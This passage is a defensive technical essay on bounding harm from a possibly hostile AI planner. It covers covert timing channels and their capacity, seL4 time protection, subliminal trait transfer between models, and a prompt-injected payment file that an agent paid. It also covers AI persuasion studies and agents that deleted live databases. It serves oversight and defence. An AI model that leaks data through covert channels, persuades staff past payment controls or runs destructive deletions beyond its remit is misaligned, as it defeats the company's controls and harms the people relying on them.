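Finding and measuring covert channels isn't worth doing while the AI system has an easier way to leak data. Gligor considers covert channels irrelevant in systems that can't stop a program from releasing its user's data through ordinary requests. If the AI system can write a free-text summary to Birch, it doesn't need to signal with job numbers.

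### How much a channel can carry

Suppose a sender can choose among n signals, each of which takes time T and always arrives intact. The channel's capacity is

log₂(n) / T.

If the sender submits one form an hour and chooses which of the 60 minutes to send it in, the channel carries 5.9 bits per hour, or about 0.0016 bits per second. If some signals take longer than others, the sender can raise the rate by using the quick ones more often, which makes the rate harder to calculate. Rates differ greatly even within one system. In Secure Xenix, Gligor calculates 47.6 bits per second for a channel that works by filling a table of files, and about 0.5 bits per second for one that works by creating and deleting directories.

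Noise reduces capacity. Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, analyses a machine that stores a single bit, which any user can flip. One user tries to send a message by flipping it or leaving it alone, while other users flip it for their own reasons. If q is the probability that the others' flips reverse the signal, the capacity in bits per use is

C = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

| Chance that other users reverse the signal | Capacity per use |
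|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

At a 10 percent error rate, a long message takes nearly twice as many uses of the channel as it would without noise. Lampson had already observed that, with a suitable code, a sender who has any effect on the machine, however small, can get a message through reliably.

The result in the last row holds only if the receiver knows nothing about the other users. If the receiver knows how many times they flipped the bit, it can correct for their flips, and the capacity returns to one bit. Millen proved that noninterference implies zero information flow, as long as the sender's inputs are independent of everyone else's. The converse fails in the 50 percent case, where the sender still affects what the receiver sees but conveys nothing. Noninterference is the safer test for a reviewer who assumes that the planner may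 be hostile, because it does not rely on noise that the planner might be able to predict.

Gligor advises estimating a covert channel's rate as if only the sender and receiver were running. Other programs on the machine can cut the rate by up to about 75 percent, but they may not always be running.

Deliberate noise has similar limits. Suppose the mail service delays each form by a random whole number of minutes from 0 to 9. The AI system can respond by using only six sending times, ten minutes apart, which the supplier can still distinguish without error. The form then carries log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits instead of 5.9, which is too few to identify one of 40 contracts but enough to identify one of the three suppliers. Sending everything at 5 p.m. removes the timing channel.

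### Official thresholds and short secrets

Because some channels are very expensive to close, designers wanted to know how fast a channel could be before it mattered. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" of 1985, suggested limits. The last column shows what each limit means for a 256-bit encryption key.

| Rate of the channel | Orange Book guidance | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
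|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | too high for a system that anyone calls secure | under 3 seconds |
| 1 to 100 bits per second | may be impractical to eliminate; be able to audit its use | 3 seconds to 4 minutes |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | acceptable in most settings; be able to audit its use | 4 to 43 minutes |
| Below 0.1 bits per second | acceptable in most settings | over 43 minutes |

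The guideline's figure of 100 bits per second came from the speed at which many computer terminals ran, which was about the same. Millen later pointed out that those terminals had mostly disappeared and that hardware channels of thousands of bits per second were nearly unavoidable.

Gligor found no specific policy that justified the numbers, and argued that the right limit depends on the secret. In one example, a system processes 10,000 satellite images of crops. A channel of 10,000 bits per second might be tolerable there, because leaking less than 0.2 percent of the images would take about an hour and an audit would probably detect it. In another example, a system generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for eight hours. Even a channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak such a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

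The timing of the supplier forms is an even harder case for the Orange Book. This channel carries only 0.0016 bits per second, about one-sixtieth of the lowest threshold, but a single use reveals which contract is cheapest.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, explain why a channel's capacity can mislead. Capacity measures the rate at which a channel can carry a very long message, but many secrets are short. In their example, a channel sends the first bit in 1 unit of time, but the second bit takes 2 units, the third takes 4, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, and the capacity is zero. The channel still sends 4 bits in 15 units of time without errors. A channel that sends 100 bits at once and then only noise also has zero capacity.

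The small message criterion, proposed as an additional test, specifies the length of message that matters, the time available, and how accurately the message has to arrive. For the example plan, the company might require that the AI system be unable to send a supplier 5 bits about the contracts within a week with 90 percent accuracy. The supplier forms fail this test if the AI system chooses the minute each one is sent. They pass if the mail service sends them all at a fixed time and no other channel remains.

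This question is more useful to a reviewer than the rate, because the plan runs for a limited time and the secrets are often tiny. But somebody has to decide how small a secret is worth protecting. To protect whether Alder's price is above $500, they would have to set the minimum at one bit.

### When a leak becomes authority

A covert channel carries only information, so it first undermines findings about secrecy. Many findings about authority remain valid. For example, a program that learns the size of the separate budget still can't spend it. Information gives authority if it is a key or reaches a cooperating program that holds permissions.

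Many systems represent a capability as a long secret number, and anyone who presents the number can use the resource. Passwords, private web links and access keys for online services all work this way. Miller and Shapiro treat plain data as limited by knowledge instead of permission, so a program can have any number it can figure out, even somebody's private key. If a 256-bit access key leaks at 0.1 bits per second, the receiver gains a new permission after 43 minutes through a path that the protection graph doesn't show.

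Leaking a capability is useless if the kernel holds it. In seL4, a program refers to a capability by its position in a list that the kernel protects, much as `cat` refers to an open file by a small number. Suppose the capability at position 7 in the contract program's list is for Alder's contract. The contract program can signal "7" to the email program, but position 7 in the email program's own list holds something else, or nothing. Kernel-held capabilities therefore prevent the contract program from leaking its authority this way, but it could still leak what the contract contains.

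A kernel can do this only on its own machine. Programs on different machines generally have to prove their rights with secret numbers, and Miller and Shapiro concede that capabilities between machines have somewhat weaker properties. A gateway that keeps the numbers from the AI system reduces the risk, and so does making them expire quickly. If a 256-bit secret number expires after 10 minutes, a channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak at most 60 bits of it, and nobody can guess the other 196.

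Gligor describes an accounts-payable program that prints cheques and should act only on instructions from trusted staff. If a stranger has hidden hostile code in the program, that code can act as a cooperating receiver for signals from a less trusted user's program. The user can then control which cheques the accounts-payable program prints, although the system does not permit the user to instruct it.

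The same thing could happen with the clerk's separate budget. Suppose the company closes every ordinary route from the AI system to the clerk, and the reviewer lowers the bound on spending from $55,000 to $5,000, the amount of the purchase order. If the clerk's payment software runs on the same machine as the AI system and contains hostile code, the AI system could signal to that code by varying the machine's load and regain access to the clerk's $50,000.

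The signal doesn't give the payment software any new permissions. Hostile payment software could have spent the $50,000 without help, so the company's possible loss is unchanged. But the signal invalidates any bound that assumes two programs can't coordinate, such as one that relies on two separate programs approving each payment. A cautious reviewer should therefore treat all the untrusted programs that share a machine as one program with all their permissions.

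### What the defences cost

The most reliable defence is to share nothing. If the contract program and the email program run on separate machines with no connection between them, they can't use disk space or job numbers to pass messages. However, this leaves some of the company's equipment idle. Dividing up a single machine has a similar drawback. Gligor notes that a system with several processors can avoid some timing channels by running only programs of the same secrecy level at the same time. But if every waiting program has a different level, all but one of the processors sit idle.

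Fixed schedules cause little trouble for three supplier forms but more for work that needs quick replies. Their predictability can also help an attacker. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes control systems that run each task at fixed intervals, which lets an attacker work out when a critical task is running and observe it. One defence is to vary the timing at random, which is compatible with confinement as long as the AI system can't influence or predict the random choices.

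Another approach is to make clocks less exact. Gligor reports that "fuzzy time", which randomises the relation between real time and the time that programs can observe, slowed one system by only 5 to 6 percent.

Some covert channels exist because a system can't run reliably without them. Moskowitz and Kang describe a payroll program that reads employees' hours from an ordinary database, then confirms that it has finished so that the database can reset the hours for the next week. The payroll program handles secret data, and it can send a message to the ordinary side by varying how long it takes to confirm. If the system blocks the confirmation, the database may erase the hours before payroll has read them. Moskowitz and Kang conclude that designers can never completely eliminate covert channels from practical systems of this kind.

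They also calculate how much added noise delays honest updates. In a database where each of 15 users can veto an update, one user can send a bit by vetoing or not vetoing. The system can hide the signal by adding random vetoes, but these block honest updates too. If each user's chance of a random veto is 10 percent, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, and an honest update takes nearly 5 attempts on average. At 30 percent, the capacity is about 0.005 bits, and an honest update takes about 210 attempts.

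Their own design, the "pump", handles confirmations better. It stores each message and confirms receipt itself, after a random delay based on how quickly the secret side has been responding. This hardly reduces performance, and it makes even a short covert message very hard to send quickly.

A company can also leave a channel open and watch for its use. Gligor warns that a reviewer often can't tell a covert signal from innocent activity in the logs. The reviewer generally can't tell what was leaked either, because the sender can encrypt the message first. Logging may deter a person who fears getting caught, but the reviewer still has to count the channel as open to get a sound bound on leakage.

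According to Millen, at least one malicious party has really tried to use a covert channel. The subject was so sensitive that the question of whether this had happened went unanswered for many years, until Bob Morris answered it with a one-word "yes" at a workshop.

### Time protection in seL4

The hardest channels to close are inside the processor. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data, and programs that take turns on a processor normally share it. A receiver can fill the cache with its own data and wait for the sender to run. If the sender uses a lot of memory, it pushes some of the receiver's data out. The receiver then times how long it takes to read its data again, and slow reads show which parts of the cache the sender used.

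The information-flow proof for seL4 doesn't cover timing. In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge, Chothia and colleagues demonstrated a timing channel in seL4 even after giving the sender and the receiver separate parts of the cache. Both programs still used the same copy of the kernel, so the sender could signal by choosing which kernel operation to request. The channel carried 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in about two-thirds of a second.

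Their remedy, time protection, has five requirements for programs that take turns on a processor:

1. The kernel clears the processor's internal caches and prediction records whenever it switches between groups of programs.
2. Each group has its own copy of the kernel, in its own part of the shared cache.
3. The kernel handles the little data that its copies still share in the same way every time.
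4. Every switch lasts as long as the slowest possible one, because the time needed to clear a cache depends on what the last program left there.
5. While a group is running, only its own devices can interrupt the processor.

With these changes, the kernel channel fell to 0.0006 bits per use, which Ge and colleagues count as closed or negligible. On the Intel processor they tested, dividing the cache slowed most of the benchmark programs by less than 2 percent, and making every switch equally long added about 0.7 percent in further tests.

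One channel on that processor stayed open, at about 0.05 bits per use, down from 2.7. Ge and colleagues attribute it to a component that fetches data before programs request it, because the channel shrank to 0.006 bits when they turned that component off. An operating system can't clear hidden state if the manufacturer provides no instruction to clear it.

Time protection also assumes that only one group of programs runs at a time. Programs running simultaneously on different parts of a chip compete for the connection to memory, which creates a channel that Ge and colleagues left out of scope. For public clouds, they consider covert channels impossible to prevent because rented machines can communicate with the outside world anyway, so they aim only to stop side channels, through which an innocent program accidentally leaks secrets to an attacker. A reviewer who suspects the AI system itself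 therefore has another reason to remove the rented machine from the plan.

Newer hardware can fill part of the gap. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) describes a new instruction that Wistoff and colleagues added to an open-source processor. The instruction resets all the hidden state in the processor core and takes a fixed minimum time. Wistoff and colleagues found that it closed every known channel of this kind on that processor. It added only 0.4 percent to the chip's circuitry and no delay beyond the time needed to clear the main data cache.

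Buckley and colleagues wanted a proof as well as measurements. Nobody can predict the exact order in which a modern processor will access memory, so they used an over-approximation. For each group of programs, they took the set of all addresses the group might access and required the whole set to lie inside that group's part of memory. Their proof covers every possible order of access within the set. In 2023 it applied only to a single processor core with completely isolated groups, and they hadn't yet connected it to the rest of the seL4 proofs.

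Special hardware doesn't solve the problem by itself. Some processors have a protected area that shields a program even from the machine's owner. *MammothDP* (2026), which describes a machine-learning system built for such hardware, notes that timing attacks can still extract secrets from it. The system therefore follows a rule that its memory accesses and branches must never depend on secret data. This protects a program that follows the rule from outside observers, but a hostile AI system would not follow it.

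### Traits passed between AI models

Language models can also hide information in ordinary-looking text, so a reviewer should assume that any free text an AI system writes may carry anything the system has read.

Training data can pass on a model's traits even when its content seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to leave only numbers, then trained a second model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training. Harmful tendencies also passed between models through filtered numbers.

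The effect generally appeared only if both models started from the same base model, or from very similar ones. Cloud and colleagues helped explain this by proving that if two models start out identical and one changes slightly, a small enough training step on the changed model's outputs can't move the other model away from it, whatever the outputs are about. Showing the second model the numbers in a prompt, without training it on them, did not transfer the preference.

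Subliminal learning is more like a side channel than a covert channel, because the first model doesn't have to be trying to send anything. The experiments don't show that a model could use it to send a message of its choice, such as Alder's price, and they don't give a capacity in bits.

Later studies differ on how easily a company could block the effect. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to a small share of the words or numbers in the training data, where models with different preferences would have chosen differently. In their experiments, small changes such as rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. But *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a deliberate attack based on the same effect that still worked after a different model paraphrased every training example.

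If the company later trains another model, such as an invoice sorter, on the AI system's output, the reviewer should draw an arrow from the AI system to the new model, even if a filter has removed everything suspicious from the data. The new model may inherit the AI system's tendencies, so the company shouldn't rely on it as an independent check on the AI system's next plan.

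## Judging harm done through permitted actions

Suppose the company closes every covert channel it can find, and a gateway blocks everything outside the trimmed plan's 45 permissions. Without breaking a rule, the AI system can still order the wrong goods, mislead the suppliers, or write something that eventually persuades the clerk to pay a bill. The review's value therefore depends on how much harm the permissions allow, and on whether a reviewer can limit that harm without understanding the plan as well as the planner does.

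### Why a map of access might be enough

The reachability argument holds even for a planner far more capable than the reviewer, because an AI system can't affect a resource if no path leads to it. Similarly, a chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's first move but knows it will be one of the 20 legal ones.

To predict the plan's results, a reviewer would need a model of the world about as good as the planner's. They would have to know, for example, how each supplier will respond to an email and what a clerk will find convincing. Mapping the plan's permissions, resources and data flows takes more routine information, such as who can open which files and which accounts can make payments. This work grows with the number of permissions and intermediaries, but it doesn't grow because the planner is cleverer.

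Miller and Shapiro point out that the card game Solitaire, like `cp`, ordinarily runs with all the user's access, so it could search the user's email for secrets and sell them. If it could only draw in its own window, receive clicks and key presses, and save one file, it couldn't steal the email even if a brilliant criminal had written it. A virus checker, by contrast, has to recognise the criminal's program, and Miller and Shapiro argue that such tools give defenders no fundamental advantage over attackers.

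Drexler applies similar reasoning to powerful AI. A system with an open-ended goal may have a motive to make secret plans to gain power, because more resources help with almost any goal. In the open agency model, each task instead has a time limit and a budget. The people in charge can also revise the work as it proceeds, which limits the harm from mistakes. Any role could go to an arbitrarily capable AI model, so Drexler's argument doesn't assume that the systems are weak.

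Critics have replied that a company can also limit a single agent's time and budget. That seems right, and it suggests that the protection comes mainly from the limits, however the company organises its AI systems. A reviewer who suspects the planner also can't rely on Drexler's point about motives, since a planner with a small task may still have larger aims. But an enforced budget limits the planner whatever its aims.

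All of this concerns resources that the AI system can't reach. A useful plan has to give the system access to some resources, and the map is much less informative about those.

### A payee named in a file

One attack got past Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda. The user told the agent to read a text file and follow the payment instructions in it. An attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request, and the agent paid.

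Every check worked as designed. The agent had permission to read the file and to send money, and its program had endorsed the file's contents because the user's task required that. An honest bill and a fraudulent one would have come from the same place with the same label. Garby and colleagues write that to tell them apart, the agent would have to judge whether the text looked suspicious, which is outside the scope of information-flow control. The labels can stop this attack only by blocking all payments based on such files, and they stopped it when the researchers turned endorsement off.

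Only two of the 1,296 attacked runs ended in a successful attack, but both involved the same task, attack and model (GPT-5.2). That combination was run only three times, so the attack succeeded in two of the three runs, and in those runs the task instructions were to trust the file.

Garby and colleagues think this is a limit of information-flow defences in general, because four independent systems still have similar failures. The evidence is a little more mixed. Only Randori and CaMeL failed on the payment file. CaMeL, TACIT and FIDES shared a different failure, which involved hotel reviews. The agent quoted a planted review word for word, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack because it searches for certain text. Still, a label can't show whether a quotation is misleading or a bill is genuine.

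A broadly worded task makes the problem worse. In another test, the user told CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely. With its policy checks off, CaMeL wrote a program that could turn instructions in the file into calls to any of its tools, so whoever wrote the file could use all of them.

The rules limit which actions an agent can take and combine, but they don't determine whether a permitted action is the right one. Muruaga calls this the "alignment boundary". In Muruaga's own tests, 60.4 percent of attacks aimed at direct harm still succeeded under the full list of prohibited combinations, because one permitted action was enough.

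The reviewer is only trying to show that the company could accept every outcome the permissions allow, not that the plan is right. If the company can afford to waste $5,000, it can approve a purchase of that size without knowing whether the AI system will choose well.

The reviewer can also turn some questions about content into questions about permissions. If the purchasing service pays only the three suppliers, at account numbers already on file, a fraudulent bill can't result in a payment to a stranger. If it accepts only products from a list, the AI system can't order anything else. This works when somebody can list the acceptable answers in advance, which isn't possible for the summary because it has too many acceptable versions. The summary might state, for example, that the company plans to double its orders, and a supplier might hire staff because of it.

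Choosing among competing plans gives a manager less control than it seems to. Picking one of eight plans supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about what the company wants, while each plan may contain pages of detail that the AI system chose. Asking for revisions supplies more, because every comment adds information.

### Messages that persuade people

A summary can also do harm by changing what its readers do. Earlier, the reviewer counted the clerk's $50,000 because the clerk might pay it, without asking how likely that was. Several large experiments show how well AI systems persuade people.

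*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Some participants then talked with an AI model that tried to get them to sign, while a control group talked with one about a neutral topic. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Afterwards, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. The researchers counted participants as having signed only if they completed every step.

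The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment compared eight strategies, such as appealing to emotion or helping people plan how they would act. All eight increased signing, by 16.2 to 23.7 points. The most effective strategy was to let the model combine the others freely.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied something closer to the clerk's job, choosing what to buy. About 2,000 people each picked one of five books. If they had chosen at random, 20 percent would have picked the sponsored one. Between 22.4 and 61.1 percent did, depending on the experimental condition.

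AI systems are also more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI model by 21.3 pence.

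The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information they provided. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A mail gateway could easily impose similar limits on length and speed.

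The limit would help less than this result suggests. The slowed-down AI system still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points, about as much as the coached debaters did. The researchers also tested the limit only on opinions, whereas the company is worried about what the clerk does. In the petition experiments, a strategy based on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. Alder's prices would also fit easily in 50 words, so a limit on length does little to prevent leaks.

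These experiments don't measure the chance that a clerk would break a payment rule. The participants were paid to take part in the conversations and risked little by signing or giving a few pence, while the clerk could lose a job. But the effect on petition signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and a clerk who pays bills all day is already inclined to pay one that looks normal.

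Persuasion fades, but this offers little protection here because the clerk has to stay persuaded only until the payment goes through. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the effect on opinions remained after a month. In the comparison with debaters and other people, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later.

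Limiting the number of attempts makes success less likely. Suppose each message has a 5 percent chance of leading to a payment, independently of the others. With three messages, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. With 50, it is about 92 percent. The reviewer should still count the full $50,000, because nobody knows the real chance per message for a capable planner that has studied this clerk.

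The AI system may also try to persuade the reviewer through its explanation of the plan, and it may argue better than a champion debater. This is one of the best reasons to work from permissions, because the reviewer can compute a bound from the company's own access records without reading the explanation.

### Where the graph stops

Miller and Shapiro divide the world into a computational system, which contains everything the analysis covers, and an external world. "Devices" sit on the boundary and connect to the external world "by unexplained means". A program can affect the external world only by sending a message to an output device, and the external world can affect a program only through an input device. Even a complete map of programs and people shows only which programs can use a device, not what happens in the external world when they use it.

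In the example plan, the purchasing service works like an output device. Between an order and its delivery some days later, the supplier may have turned away another customer or raised its prices. The suppliers' web pages work like an input device. If Alder changes its price page because of the order, the AI system can learn something through a route that isn't in the graph.

A cautious reviewer can cover such routes by adding one node for the outside world, with arrows to it from every output device and from it to every input device. The earlier route to the payroll file, in which a supplier put the contents on a web page, was one such route. The extra node keeps the answers about information sound, though more of them become "maybe". It doesn't show how large or harmful an effect is, so an order for $5,000 of paper looks the same on the graph as an order for $5,000 of flammable solvent.

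Researchers who prove theorems about agents generally leave out harm done through permitted actions. Zhu and Wang, for instance, exclude unobservable real-world consequences from their proofs. The reviewer can still limit how much goes out through each device, which is sometimes enough.

### Knight Capital and the unlinked limit

Stock markets are a good test of such limits because nobody can reliably predict how a market will react to a burst of orders. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a market access rule for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. The rule requires these brokers to have controls designed to block orders that would take them past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates.

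Knight Capital, a large US broker, broke this rule, and on August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened:

1. Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones. In 2003, Knight stopped using one of the router's functions but left the code in place.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped this function once it had filled an order. Nobody tested the function again.
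3. In 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
4. When the market opened, that server ran the old function, which sent orders without ever stopping.

The router had permission to send orders to the market. While processing 212 small orders, it made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short.

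The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The positions reached more than 3,000 times that amount. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in under a second. An automatic stop at that point would have prevented nearly all of the loss, even before anyone understood the error.

Knight had controls, but they were in the wrong places. Several of them checked orders before they reached the router, so they couldn't catch an error inside it. A monitoring screen showed positions after the trades, but it gave no alerts and didn't display the limits. Staff saw the positions growing and tried to fix the software while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to fail in the same way. In the example plan, the $5,000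 limit therefore belongs at the last step before an order leaves the company, where it can block the order automatically.

A capital limit protects the broker much better than it protects everybody else. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. A limit on Knight's total would have reduced these effects without putting a firm bound on them, because a $2 million order barely moves the stock price of a very large company but can move a small company's a lot. Several brokers could also sell at once, each within its own limit.

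### A deleted database

A spending limit does not protect data. In February 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of an online course platform, using access its user had given it. The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes the loss in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform's state file lists the resources it manages, and the `destroy` command deletes everything on that list. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and began to create a second set.

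Grigorev stopped this and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live platform. When the agent had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates one at a time, it proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner method, and Grigorev let it go ahead. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon, the cloud provider, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it a day later.

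Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. The mistake explains why the loss happened that night, but someone reviewing the agent's permissions would have seen the danger earlier. The agent could run any Terraform command with credentials that covered the live database, so it was always permitted to delete the database. Its permission to run `destroy` never changed, but what the command deleted depended on a file that the agent could replace. A reviewer should therefore treat anyone who can change such a file as able to choose what the command deletes.

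The agent had advised Grigorev to keep the new website's resources separate from the course platform's, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Separate accounts with separate credentials would have prevented the agent from accessing the database.

Afterwards, Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and turned on a setting that blocks deletion. An agent with enough access could turn that setting off, so it protects against accidents more than against a hostile agent. Grigorev also set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and a nightly test that restores one and reads from it. If an agent can't reach the nightly backups, even a hostile one can destroy only about a day's changes.

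Delaying deletion helps in a similar way. Also in 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, deleted the company's live database at Railway, a cloud provider. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent had guessed that the command would affect only a test environment. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent had found a stored credential with access to the whole account. Railway delayed deletions made through its website for 48 hours so that people could undo them, but it did not delay deletions that programs made through its direct interface. Railway recovered the data and now applies the delay to both.

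Delaying deletions by 48 hours makes a wrong deletion fairly harmless if somebody notices in time, but it can't undo a leak. For each irreversible action in a plan, a reviewer should ask whether a reversible version would work.

### Small plans that add up

A company that approves one plan will probably approve many more like it. Twenty plans a day, each with one order of up to $5,000, could cost $100,000 a day. A reviewer who looked at each plan separately would see nothing unusual. The AI system might also have split one large project into small plans that would each pass review.

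The company can solve this for anything it can count by setting a common limit across all plans, like the shared count for helpers. For example, it can limit monthly spending, messages or new accounts, as it would for an employee. However, Zhu and Wang's design adds up only grants made under the same version of the policy, so a reviewer should ask what happens to the totals when the policy changes.

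Permissions are harder to add up than money, because those that are harmless apart can end up in different plans. Suppose Monday's plan may read the payroll file and write to a shared folder, and Tuesday's plan may read that folder and email suppliers. Let G₁ and G₂ be the two protection graphs, and let B(G) be the set of effects that a graph allows. Then

B(G₁) ∪ B(G₂) ⊂ B(G₁ ∪ G₂).

The set on the right includes sending payroll data to a supplier, which is in neither B(G₁) nor B(G₂). The reviewer therefore has to merge the graphs before computing the bound. The merged graph should include earlier plans whose files, accounts or helpers still exist, because a later plan can use them.

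Some harms build up without involving any quantity the company could limit. Suppose the AI system writes an accurate summary every month that dwells slightly more on Birch's late deliveries than on Alder's. After two years, the company may buy everything from Alder, which can then raise its prices. Every order would still have been within its limit. A map of the AI system's access would not show this harm, but someone might notice it by comparing the company's suppliers and prices with those of two years earlier.

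### Harms from the example plan

The table below covers the trimmed plan, in which the AI system reads 40 contracts and the suppliers' web pages, emails a free-text summary to three suppliers and places one order. Every entry depends on the assumption that the gateway and the company's other services enforce the plan's limits. "Bounded" means that the reviewer needs no further assumption.

| Harm | Result | Reason or assumption | Extra check that would help |
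|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked contracts | Not bounded, for the 40 contracts | Free text can carry anything the AI system has read | Replace the summary with a fixed form, filled in by a program that never reads the contracts and sent at a set time |
| Overspending by the AI system itself | Bounded at $5,000 | The purchasing service accepts one order | Set a monthly limit across all plans |
| Payroll access | Bounded under an assumption | Nobody who can open the file passes it on, and the AI system's machine has no identity that can read it | Find out what the clerk can open, and inspect the machine's access settings |
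| A wrong purchase | Bounded at $5,000 under an assumption | The goods do no damage beyond their price | Restrict orders to listed products, and compare the quantity with the stock records |
| A misleading summary | Not bounded | The effect depends on what readers believe and do | Have somebody compare the summary with the contracts and remove any promises |
| A persuaded clerk | Bounded at $50,000 under an assumption | The clerk can do nothing harmful except pay from the separate budget | Have the bank require a second signature from somebody who checks each payment against a budget approved before the plan began |
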